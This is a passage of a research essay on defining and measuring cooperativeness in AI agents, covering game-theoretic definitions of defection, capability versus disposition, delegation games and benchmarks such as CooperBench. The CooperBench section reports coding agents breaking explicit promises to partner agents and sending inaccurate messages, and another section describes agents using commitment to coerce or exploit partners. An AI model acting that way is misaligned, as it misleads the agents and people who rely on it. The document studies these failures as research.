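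Other payoffs can satisfy T > R > P > S and give different verdicts:

| T, R, P, S | Defecting against a cooperator | Defecting against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | own 3 → 5, total 6 → 5: defection | own 0 → 1, total 5 → 2: defection |
| 8, 3, 1, 0 | own 3 → 8, total 6 → 8: not a defection | own 0 → 1, total 8 → 2: defection |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | own 4 → 5, total 8 → 5: defection | own 0 → 3, total 5 → 6: not a defection |

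*Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that Turner quotes, describes defecting as "take some value for yourself, but destroy value in the process". Defecting against a cooperator creates value in games like the second one, so the post suggests calling them Too Many Cooks instead of prisoner's dilemmas. It does not object to the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games like the third. Turner proves that at least one of the two moves is a defection in every prisoner's dilemma. If the first move is not a defection, then T + S is at least 2R, which is more than 2P, so the second must be.

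In the first two games, a player who stops cooperating with a partner that is exploiting it counts as defecting, because the player saves 1 point while the total falls by 3 or 6. But few people would call the player uncooperative for this, and Axelrod recommends doing so in his list.

The choice of reference policies causes a more serious problem. Suppose that two players always defect and we take their actual behavior as the reference. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player counts as defecting under the definition, and the pair passes the test even though it does worst in the game.

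If we apply the definition to policies for the whole repeated game, two GRIM players in a game that is likely to continue are also in equilibrium and have no opportunity to defect. Turner's definition of cooperation requires such an opportunity, so they do not count as cooperating either, even though they cooperate in every round.

One way to avoid the first problem is to use the policies with the highest total payoff as the reference. Each permanent defector then counts as defecting, because it departs from mutual cooperation. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* uses this approach to build an agent for Markov games. The agent first learns the policies that maximise the two players' combined payoff. During play, it estimates how much its partner gains from each move compared with the move the cooperative policy would have made. It adds up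 these gains and, once the total passes a threshold, switches to a defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.

The agent only needs to check whether its partner gains relative to the reference. When the reference has the highest possible total payoff, the agent loses at least as much as the partner gains. Because the agent measures gains instead of moves, it also doesn't punish a partner for cooperating in a different but equally good way.

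The method assumes that any two cooperative policies work together and that all of them divide the total payoff in the same way. Otherwise, the players must also agree on how to cooperate. The paper calls the sum of payoffs a natural objective for symmetric games but says that other situations may need a different one, so how to weight each player's payoff remains an open question.

### When hunting hare is a defection

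In a stag hunt, whether hunting hare counts as defection depends on what the partner is likely to do. Suppose that two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If the players choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the reference policies, the player hunts stag, and the partner hunts stag with probability p.

| | Player hunts stag | Player hunts hare |
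|---|---|---|
| Player's expected payoff | 4p | 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p |
| Expected total | 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p | 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p |

The player gains by switching to hare if 2 + p > 4p, which means p < 2/3. The total payoff falls if 4 − p < 3 + 5p, which means p > 1/6. Hunting hare is therefore a defection only when p, the probability that the partner hunts stag, is between 1/6 and 2/3.

Below 1/6, the partner is probably hunting hare, so waiting for a stag would waste the player's time and do the partner little good. Between the two bounds, the player avoids a personal risk that would be worth taking for the pair. Turner shows that every stag hunt has such a range. In the stag hunt used earlier, where two hare hunters get 3 each, the range runs from 3/8, where an altruist with α = 1 becomes willing to hunt stag, to 3/4, where a selfish player does.

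Above 2/3, hunting hare is bad for the player as well. If the partner is certain to hunt stag, the player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4, and the total falls from 8 to 3. This reduces the pair's total far more than defection does in the running prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't a defection because the player gains nothing. The definition therefore doesn't cover sabotage, whether from spite, fear or incompetence, and an agent that never defects in Turner's sense may still do a great deal of damage. In a later discussion, Turner called this kind of choice worse than a defection.

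The range also explains how two hunters can disagree about whether anyone defected. One believes they had both agreed to hunt stag, while the other thought the first would probably not turn up. By the second hunter's estimate of p, hunting hare may have been the best choice for both. They have to agree on which probability to use before they can settle the disagreement.

### Objections from readers

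Several readers discussing the definition online asked where the weights would come from. One imagined leaving potatoes at a neighbour's empty house and taking milk in return. If a nearby market sells both, its prices give a rate of exchange. On a desert island there is no such rate, and someone accused of taking too much milk can always reply that milk matters more to them.

Turner answered that he was not trying to solve this problem. His definition determines what counts as defection once the weights are given, and he meant it to describe behaviour, not to prescribe what is fair. For experiments with learning agents, he would give the agents identical reward functions. This is reasonable when programmers choose the rewards, but it helps much less in the milk example, because the neighbours would disagree about the weights.

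The same reader described two people who repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. One thought he should be allowed to defect now and then to even out their winnings, while the other thought they should always cooperate. The reader believed both were trying to cooperate and disagreed only about the terms. The reader suggested reserving the word "defection" for moves that a player knows will leave the players short of a Pareto-optimal outcome. Turner objected that exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma usually leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome too. The suggested definition avoids the need for weights, but it usually wouldn't count this exploitation as defection.

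Another reader tied defection to broken agreements, saying that someone defects by benefiting from a departure from what the group expects. Turner asked whether it would be defection to propose sharing a resource equally in a group that expects nobody to take any, even though everyone would be better off. The reader said it would be if the group had agreed that nobody should have any, and added that an agreement could include an exception for Pareto improvements.

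These two accounts can disagree in both directions. A player who breaks a promise and gains 10 points while the partner loses 9 does not lower the total, whereas a player who defects from mutual cooperation with a stranger lowers it without breaking any promise. A third reader argued that the payoffs should already include the distress of a broken promise and the damage to future cooperation. That would reduce the disagreement, but someone would have to measure those harms, which are missing from a table of points or apples.

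The account based on agreements also covers groups of players who deviate together. Two players may be able to gain at a third player's expense by jointly leaving a Nash equilibrium that neither would leave individually. Turner's conditions don't cover this case because they apply to one player at a time.

### Labelling whole policies

Turner hoped that his definition would help classify what learning agents do. In Gathering, for example, researchers could choose a set of policies that don't use the beam and test for defections against that set, instead of counting how often an agent fires. He acknowledged that someone would still have to choose the reference.

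Willis and colleagues' conditions for a Markov social dilemma don't need a reference in this sense, because they label entire policies. Under these conditions, every agent has an opportunity to defect in Turner's sense with equal weights, because cooperating must always raise the total and defecting must sometimes benefit the defector. The conditions also classify two permanent defectors as expected, since either could raise the total from 2 to 5 by cooperating.

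Other researchers put less emphasis on the total payoff. Leibo and colleagues require 2R > T + S, so a player who defects from mutual cooperation lowers the total, but they don't require a lone cooperator to raise it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier definition to more than two players and drops the 2R > T + S condition. It requires that mutual cooperation be better for a player than mutual defection or being exploited, and that players have a motive to defect, either greed or fear.

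The last three columns below show which games qualify as dilemmas under each definition.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Can a player defect from mutual cooperation, in Turner's sense? | Leibo and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma (8, 3, 1, 0) | no | no | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 4, 3, 0) | yes | yes | yes | no |
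| Stag hunt (3, 4, 2, 0) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Chicken (4, 3, 0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring cooperation to always raise the total therefore excludes some prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, but it gives the label "cooperative" a fixed meaning in the games that remain. Under the definition used by Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, a player in the second game can lower the total from 8 to 6 by switching to the "cooperative" action.

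To test their conditions, Willis and colleagues used policies trained only on their own rewards as defectors and policies trained with reward exchange as cooperators. They ran 225 episodes for each possible number of cooperators. In Commons Harvest, the total reward rose with every cooperator added, but an agent always earned more by defecting. The defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators showed more restraint.

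In Clean Up, both kinds of policy tended to clean the river, but the cooperators usually started when pollution was lower. A policy that often does useful work can therefore be labeled "defecting" because another policy does more. If researchers found a better cleaning policy, the current cooperators could become the defectors in a new comparison. The labels rank the two sets of policies against each other, but don't show how close either comes to the best possible total.

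All these tests also hold the other players' policies fixed while one player changes, so they leave out any effect an agent has by changing how others behave. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in a harvesting game where players could fine one another. Some of the agents were averse to earning less than others, which gave them a motive to fine anyone who took too many apples. Even one such agent increased the total harvest, because its fines discouraged the others from overharvesting. With the others' policies held fixed, the fines would only have lowered the total.

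## Cooperativeness as capability and as disposition

A low joint payoff shows that cooperation failed, but not why. Suppose an agent plays many rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma with a partner who would cooperate if the agent did, and both end up with 1 point per round. The agent may not have realised that the partner would reciprocate, so it never tried cooperating. Or it may have understood this and turned down mutual cooperation because it was holding out for the three-round cycle described earlier, in which it would average 4.33 points and the partner 1.

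An agent may fail to cooperate because it does not see the gain from cooperating or because it is holding out for a larger share. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A more accurate model of its partner would help the first agent, but the second would use that model to work out how little the partner would settle for. Researchers in Cooperative AI therefore distinguish an agent's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, from its dispositions or propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A tester could tell the two agents apart by having the partner offer mutual cooperation outright, in a form the agent can verify. The first agent would accept the offer and the second would refuse it.

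### From four capabilities to two research areas

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It organises the field around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Small games show what each capability adds.

Understanding means taking into account what actions will lead to and what other agents will do. In the example, two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D:

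| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row mostly wants to work on the same problem as Column. If Row doesn't know Column's preferences and thinks Column is less than about 52% likely to choose C, Row does better by choosing D. They then work apart and get 0 and 0.5 instead of 1 each. This failure comes from Row's ignorance of Column's preferences, not from greed.

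In the stag hunt, knowing the payoffs isn't enough to tell a player what to do, because the game has two equilibria. Communication helps, since a hunter who says "stag" and is believed then has good reason to hunt stag. Communication is less useful in chicken, where a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. Commitment can settle chicken, and it can also solve the prisoner's dilemma. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does, the partner gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Institutions, including conventions, norms and laws, supply the reputations and penalties that make many commitments believable.

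Dafoe and colleagues describe these capabilities as mostly cognitive skills, along with some properties of hardware and institutions. An agent that can sign an enforceable contract in one setting may have no way to bind itself in another, so its capabilities have to be described relative to a setting.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss dispositions only briefly in the 2020 agenda. They cover Tit for Tat under "understanding", treating its opening cooperation as an implicit prediction that the partner may reciprocate and its forgiveness as a prediction that cooperation can recover after a mistake. Near the end, they ask whether researchers could build tests for the "coercive disposition" of AI agents.

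According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the agenda led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. That foundation, the Cooperative AI Foundation, now treats capabilities and propensities as separate research areas. Its page *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites work on defining and measuring what systems can do. Its companion page on propensities gives as examples valuing a particular idea of fairness, seeking influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. The altruism weight α also describes a propensity, but a single weight could not represent most of the others. The Foundation gives punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can help or harm cooperation depending on the context. Punishment that deters defection can also prolong a conflict that began by accident, as happens when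 Tit for Tat is played with noise.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that an altruistic agent that others can exploit, such as one that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, is unlikely to be deployed in most real situations. This is a good reason to fund other work, but not to change the definition. Someone who defines cooperativeness by α could agree that such an agent is unlikely to be deployed and still call it cooperative.

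A better reason is that the Foundation wants propensities that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present, and unconditional cooperation with a constant defector benefits only the defector.

### Why the same skills serve threats

An agent that can commit to reciprocating can also use commitment to exploit its partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it could commit to cooperating in two rounds out of every five as long as the partner cooperates in all of them, and to defecting forever otherwise. If the partner complies, the partner averages 1.2 points per round and the agent averages 4.2. A partner who refuses averages at most 1. The exploiting agent needs the same means of commitment as an agent offering mutual cooperation, and differs only in what it commits to.

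Modelling others is just as useful for coercion. To set its demand at two rounds in five, the agent has to know what the partner would get by refusing. Dafoe and colleagues add that an agent has to learn to send messages that others will take as honest and to recognise deception in theirs, and that both skills also help a liar.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that improvements in coercion mostly cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train, while improvements in cooperation add up. They acknowledge that this works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. In chicken, two drivers who both learn to commit to going straight crash and get 0 each, so their improvements don't cancel out. Dafoe and colleagues reply that destructive abilities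 often deter their own use, citing the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. But this argument requires both sides to have the ability, and the Foundation lists unequal capabilities as a subject that still needs research.

Some capabilities may favour cooperation more than others. A listener can ignore a cheap-talk channel if using it doesn't benefit them. A partner can refuse a bad contract that requires both signatures, whereas a driver in a game of Chicken can throw away the steering wheel without the other driver's consent. The Foundation is particularly interested in definitions and measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, because developers could then advance the safer capabilities first.

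More skill can also reduce cooperation without any threats. When players know which round is last, reasoning backward from it eliminates cooperation only if they continue all the way to the first round. Players who reason back only a few rounds may cooperate for most of the game.

### Measuring the parts in delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a related split a mathematical form. In a delegation game, each person, called a principal, has one agent, and only the agents act. The game has two payoff tables, one for what the agents pursue and one for what the principals want. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well the arrangement works:

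- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale both sets of payoffs, so that payoffs expressing the same preferences become identical. Alignment is then 1 − ½ × the distance between them. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do: (payoff obtained − worst available) / (best available − worst available).
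- **Collective alignment** compares the agents with one another. It is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more.
- **Collective capability** is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible total that the agents can be relied on to close, after allowing for individual mistakes.

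Alignment depends only on the payoffs, while capability depends on how the agents play. Under the distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment is 0.08 in the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, 0.29 in the stag hunt and 0.33 in chicken.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects nine times in ten has an individual capability of 0.9, and a player who always cooperates has 0, because cooperating is the worst response to anything the partner does. Two successful cooperators would therefore count as incapable if the definition were taken literally. The definition makes sense only as a measure of how an agent performs when acting alone, and Sourbut and colleagues do use separate observations of agents acting alone and together to estimate the capability measures.

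Their example of how principals lose welfare has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beach road. Here the first car's payoff, or its passenger's, comes first:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach road, beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

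The passengers could get a total of 10, but each car gets a higher payoff on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get a total of 5. Neither car has made a mistake in pursuing its own payoff, so none of the loss comes from a lack of individual capability. Individual alignment is 5/6 for the second car and only 1/3 for the first, whose passenger would prefer the beach road when the motorway is busy.

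Suppose first that the cars learn to cooperate fully but keep their own payoffs. They take different roads, which raises their own total from 6 to 8. The passengers get either 10 or 6, depending on which car takes the beach road, and the cars have no reason to prefer either arrangement. Suppose instead that the cars adopt their passengers' payoffs but each still acts for itself. There are again two possible outcomes, both equilibria: one gives the passengers 10 and the other gives them 6. The passengers are sure of 10 only if both changes happen.

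Either change may therefore recover 1 point or all 5, so the loss doesn't divide into fixed shares. What Sourbut and colleagues prove is an upper limit on the principals' loss. One term in it covers misalignment between agents and principals, and another covers differences in how the two payoff tables weight the players. The rest, apart from a conversion between the agents' units and the principals', is

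(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀).

Here w* is the agents' highest possible welfare, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ is their lowest possible welfare when they make mistakes as large as their individual capabilities allow. In the prisoner's dilemma, where welfare is the sum of the two agents' payoffs, w* is 6 and w₀ is 2. Two agents that make no individual mistakes and have a collective capability of ½ therefore lose at most 2 points between them.

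Collective alignment limits a different loss, the one caused by conflicts of interest. Each car's favourite outcome is worth 6 to it, so the cars would get 12 between them if both could have their favourite, but no choice of roads gives them a total above 8. The cars cannot recover the other 4 points by being more skilled.

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games in which they varied one measure and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attributed this to the ease of coordinating in small games.

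The framework separates preferences from performance, which isn't quite the same as separating disposition from capability. For agents that make no individual mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma, collective capability is (total − 2)/4, the same score that Stastny and colleagues' formula gives for the total payoff. Two agents that cannot find a way to cooperate score 0, and so do two that could easily cooperate but each insist on the larger share. The alignment measures don't distinguish these pairs either, because both can have the same payoffs. The pairs differ in how they bargain, which none of the four measures isolates.

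Capability is also harder to estimate than alignment. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the payoffs of whatever outcomes occur. To estimate capability, the observer must know what the agents could have achieved, and agents whose abilities stay fixed may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison. Sourbut and colleagues obtain upper limits on capability by assuming that no payoff is negative. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest total payoff observed divided by the highest, given enough observations. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, their estimates of alignment were much more accurate than their estimates of capability.

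### Inferring reciprocity and forgiveness from contest scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to infer separate abilities from the results of a contest based on the Melting Pot test environments. Twenty-three teams took part. In the final phase, their agents faced 51 scenarios they had not seen before, each with its own set of other players. Most entries played every scenario 80 times, and an entry's score was the average reward of its submitted agents.

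The contest's organisers had tagged each scenario with its social demands, chosen from a list of 16. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate tags and kept only those associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor in a group.

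Their method, called a measurement layout, is a statistical model that explains scores by comparing what a task demands with what an agent can do. It gives each entry seven abilities between 0 and 1 and a "base chance". The expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven numbers, one for each possible demand. The number is the matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. An entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a forgiveness ability of 0.5 would have an expected score of 0.9⁷, or 0.48, in a scenario with no demands and 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or 0.27, in one that demands only forgiveness. Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another.

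Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of each entry's data and tested it on the rest. In most cases it predicted scores better than the entry's average did, but for several entries neither this model nor three standard prediction methods worked well. The researchers therefore interpreted an entry's profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores.

Among these entries, some with lower contest scores had much higher reciprocity and convention following than some with higher scores. The entries hardly differed in forgiveness, teaching or time pressure. The high scorers stood out for their base chance, meaning they did well where the scenario made none of the seven demands. The organisers had also reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading entries may have won by doing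 well in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

This is good evidence that a high score in a cooperation contest does not necessarily show cooperative skill. It is weaker evidence about particular skills. The tags for teaching and sanctioning appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so the "teaching" ability could just as well be called a sanctioning ability. The tags for time pressure, ostracism and partner choice also appeared in the same scenarios as one another. The researchers recommend tags that overlap less and appear in more scenarios.

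### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination in software development with 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two features to add to the same program. In the paired setting, two agents each implement one feature in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge their changes and run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo setting, one agent implements both features.

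In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes. But a joint solution always exists, because the researchers wrote one for each group of features and checked that it passed all the tests.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent implementing both features. The drop averaged 30% across models and was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. These models date from 2025, so their success rates aren't a reliable guide to current systems.

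Messages between the agents substantially reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague, inaccurate or too late to be useful. Agents also broke explicit promises and held mistaken beliefs about what their partners were doing. Occasionally a pair negotiated or divided the work well.

The solo setting is a useful control because it shows that the same model can often program both features on its own. However, a solo agent reads both feature descriptions and sees all of its own changes, whereas a paired agent has to learn about the other half through messages. The gap between solo and paired performance therefore includes the effect of splitting up the information as well as any lack of skill in handling it.

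*CooperBench* mainly tests capability, since both agents fail if their changes can't be merged and neither gains from spoiling the other's work. Agents that broke promises in these tasks had no obvious benefit from doing so, so they more likely lost track of the plan. In a mixed-motive game, a broken promise might instead reveal a disposition to exploit. Because the benchmark gives agents no obvious reason to break promises, an agent that did well on it might still break them when it stood to gain.

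### Can either be observed without the other?

An agent that lacks the relevant capability gives no evidence of its disposition, because it could not have done otherwise. For example, an agent that cannot recognise a mutually beneficial offer will never knowingly refuse one, so we cannot infer its willingness to cooperate from the lack of refusals. A tester can supply the missing capability, for instance by stating the payoffs, making the offer explicit and guaranteeing that the partner will keep to it. The agent's answer then depends much less on its skill.

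Such a test shows what the agent prefers among options that someone else has found. The agent may behave differently once it can find options itself, including threats it had never considered. Further training can also change an agent's disposition, and the Foundation asks for research on how well propensities withstand it.

To test whether an unwilling agent is capable of cooperating, the tester gives it a reason to cooperate, such as a reward equal to the joint payoff, and sees what it achieves. If it reliably succeeds, it has the capability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the reward may not have changed what the agent was trying to do. Measuring a disposition requires repeated opportunities to cooperate, because a disposition concerns how often the agent does so.

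The "forgiveness" in Tešić and colleagues' model doesn't fit well as either a capability or a disposition. Forgiving takes almost no ability, because any program can cooperate after a defection. Judging whether the defection was a mistake and whether the partner will return to cooperation is harder. An entry could lose reward in scenarios tagged with forgiveness because it judges this poorly, or because it judges well but retaliates anyway, and the model would assign it a low forgiveness ability in both cases. It would assign a high ability to an entry that earned a high reward in those scenarios without forgiving anyone.

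The number therefore measures how well an entry does in scenarios where the organisers thought forgiveness was needed. A researcher could measure an entry's tendency to forgive by counting, in the recordings of those scenarios, how often it resumed cooperation after a partner defected. Measuring its ability to forgive could involve retraining it with a reward for restoring cooperation and checking whether it learned to tell partners who had defected by mistake from those who would defect again.

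## Does cooperativeness lie in the policy, the objective or the outcome?

Axelrod's properties describe an agent's policy, an altruism weight describes its objective, and joint welfare describes an outcome. The choice among the three often makes no practical difference, because an agent that wants its partner to do well usually acts cooperatively and brings about good results. But an agent can be cooperative by one of these standards and not by another, and this happens even with four very simple agents in the running prisoner's dilemma example.

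### Four agents in 200-round matches

Always Cooperate and Always Defect do what their names suggest. The third agent is selfish and plays Tit for Tat because it expects its partners to reciprocate. The fourth, the sum-maximiser, knows its partner's policy and does whatever gives the two players the highest combined score. Each match lasts 200 rounds, but no player knows in advance when it will end.

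The table gives the agent's score first and its partner's second. The partner in the last column, the Reformer, defects until the agent defects once, after which the Reformer always cooperates.

| Agent | with Always Cooperate | with Always Defect | with Tit for Tat | with the Reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 600, 600 | 0, 1,000 | 600, 600 | 0, 1,000 |
| Always Defect | 1,000, 0 | 200, 200 | 204, 199 | 996, 1 |
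| Selfish Tit for Tat | 600, 600 | 199, 204 | 600, 600 | 597, 597 |
| Sum-maximiser | 600, 600 | 0, 1,000 | 600, 600 | 598, 598 |

The definitions disagree most about play with Always Defect. Tit for Tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, so it finishes with 199 points and the defector with 204, a total of 403. Always Cooperate finishes with 0 and the defector with 1,000. Always Cooperate is therefore far more cooperative by total score, even though it lets its partner exploit it. Tit for Tat does better on Axelrod's list, because Always Cooperate never retaliates. The Pareto criterion ranks neither outcome above the other, since the agent scores 199 points more in the first and the defector scores 796 more in the second.

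Pareto optimality does separate the two results, but in an odd way. The scores of 0 and 1,000 are Pareto optimal, while those of 199 and 204 are not, because both players would prefer 600 each. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) proposes convergence to a Pareto-optimal outcome as a key goal for learning agents. He adds that no agent can achieve one against a partner that always defects. Strictly speaking, Always Cooperate does achieve one, but it scores 0.

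| Test | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Selfish Tit for Tat | Sum-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with cooperation and returns to it when the partner does | yes | no | yes | yes, but opens with a defection against the Reformer |
| Retaliates | no | defects regardless | yes | only if this raises the total |
| Has a positive altruism weight | unknown | unknown | no | yes, α = 1 |
| Accepts a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation | yes | no | yes | yes |
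| Total with Always Defect | 1,000 | 400 | 403 | 1,000 |
| Gains by leaving mutual cooperation and lowers the total (Turner) | no | yes | no | no |
| Capability and disposition | willing, skill unknown | unwilling or unable | willing while it pays | willing, skill depends on predicting partners |

Every test that has a clear result for Always Defect classifies it as uncooperative. The definitions differ on the other three agents, mostly over whether a cooperative agent should tolerate exploitation and whether its reasons matter.

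### Different objectives, identical play

The selfish reciprocator (α = 0) and the sum-maximiser (α = 1) both cooperate in all 200 rounds when paired with Tit for Tat, so their records are identical even though their objectives differ.

More data of the same kind would not help. In a match with Tit for Tat, the two scores never differ by more than 5 points, so an agent can change its partner's score only by changing its own in the same direction. Over a long match, the objective "own payoff + α × partner's payoff" is therefore almost the same as (1 + α) × own payoff. An agent with any α above −1 maximises this by cooperating in every round, provided that the match is likely enough to continue. The chance of another round must be at least 2/3 for a selfish agent (α = 0) and at least 7/8 for a spiteful agent with α = −1/2.

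Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows how little an observer can infer from a single equilibrium. An observer who sees two hunters both choose stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The other payoffs could be anything. In one game that fits the observation, hunting stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. In another, a lone stag hunter gets −1 and two hare hunters get −10 each, so the game also has equilibria in which exactly one player hunts stag, as in chicken. An observer who guessed the wrong game would mispredict what the hunters do after any change in the situation.

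### Partners that separate the objectives

A tester can learn α only from situations in which agents with different weights would choose different moves. This table shows what agents that understand their situation would do.

| Situation | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long match with Tit for Tat | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Partner that will always defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
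| Known last round with a partner that will cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

Pairing an agent with a constant defector therefore distinguishes a selfish reciprocator from an equal-weight altruist. If the tester also pairs the agent with a cooperator in a known last round, the two results together place α in one of three ranges, divided at the earlier thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3. The tester can narrow the range by changing the temptation payoff T. Lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces the α needed to cooperate with a cooperator in the last round from 2/3 to 1/3. An agent that cooperates at T = 4 and defects at T = 5 therefore has an α between 1/3 and 2/3.

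A selfish agent would also be tempted to defect against a partner that always cooperates, but only if it discovered that it could do so safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Tit for Tat cannot distinguish between policies that never defect first, so it misses the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators. A selfish agent committed to Tit for Tat therefore looks generous when it plays Always Cooperate, because it gets 600 points when it could have had 1,000.

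A single defection is also weak evidence that an agent is selfish. Suppose the sum-maximiser doesn't know its partner's policy and sees it defect in the first round. Punishing a partner that never changes lowers the pair's total by 3 points, as calculated earlier, while punishing the Reformer raises it by 195 over the rest of the match. The sum-maximiser should therefore retaliate if it thinks the chance that its partner will reform is greater than 1 in 66. Unlike the selfish reciprocator, it stops retaliating once it is convinced that the partner will never change.

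Agents that choose with some randomness reveal more than perfect maximisers, because the rate at which they cooperate shows how strongly they prefer it. But observing an agent with only one partner may not be enough to tell how much it cares about that partner. Suppose an agent's odds of cooperating are e^(ηd), where d is how much more cooperating is worth to it than defecting and η measures how consistently it picks the better move. With a constant defector, an agent with α = 1/2 and η = 1 cooperates 73% of the time. So does an agent with α = 1 and η = 1/3, which cares more about its partner but chooses less consistently. Observing them with a constant cooperator tells them apart, since the first then cooperates 38% of the time and the second 58%.

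Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this problem in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds in a similarly noisy way. They prove that in some games, no method can reliably find a good policy for the leader from the follower's responses to one fixed policy, even with unlimited data. They therefore let the leader choose policies that probe the follower's objective. The leader's loss from relying on its estimate of that objective then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations, and no method can improve on that rate by much.

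### Evidence from people and language models

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, compared how 278 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with how generously they later shared $6 with a stranger. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed one move in eight. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

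When the partner gained only 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more. In the other groups, where selfish players could sustain cooperation, giving did not predict how often a person cooperated. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperated in the repeated game mainly out of long-term self-interest. Sharing $6 is an imperfect measure of altruism, but the pattern is consistent with the calculation above, in that altruism shows in behaviour mainly where cooperating isn't already in a player's self-interest.

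A known last round gives a more direct test, because nobody can punish a defection in it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in ten-round games. Some models still cooperated most of the time in the last round, whereas people typically do so 10–20% of the time. These models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning. The paper suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake but cannot rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end of the game. A tester could check by telling these models to maximise their own points. If they then defected in the last round, ignorance of how to score more would no longer explain their earlier cooperation.

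The test also fails if the players don't know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error of this kind in its first version, which compared the models' play with the constant defection that theory predicts when both players know the game's length. The prompts gave the current round number but never the total. Cooperation stayed at about 89–95% through round 15, but a selfish player who expected the game to continue could have cooperated as often.

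### Policies and what could complete them

The best reason to define cooperativeness by policy is that an agent's moves affect its partner, who can usually see them. If two agents would respond to every history in the same way, a partner has no reason to prefer one to the other, whatever their objectives.

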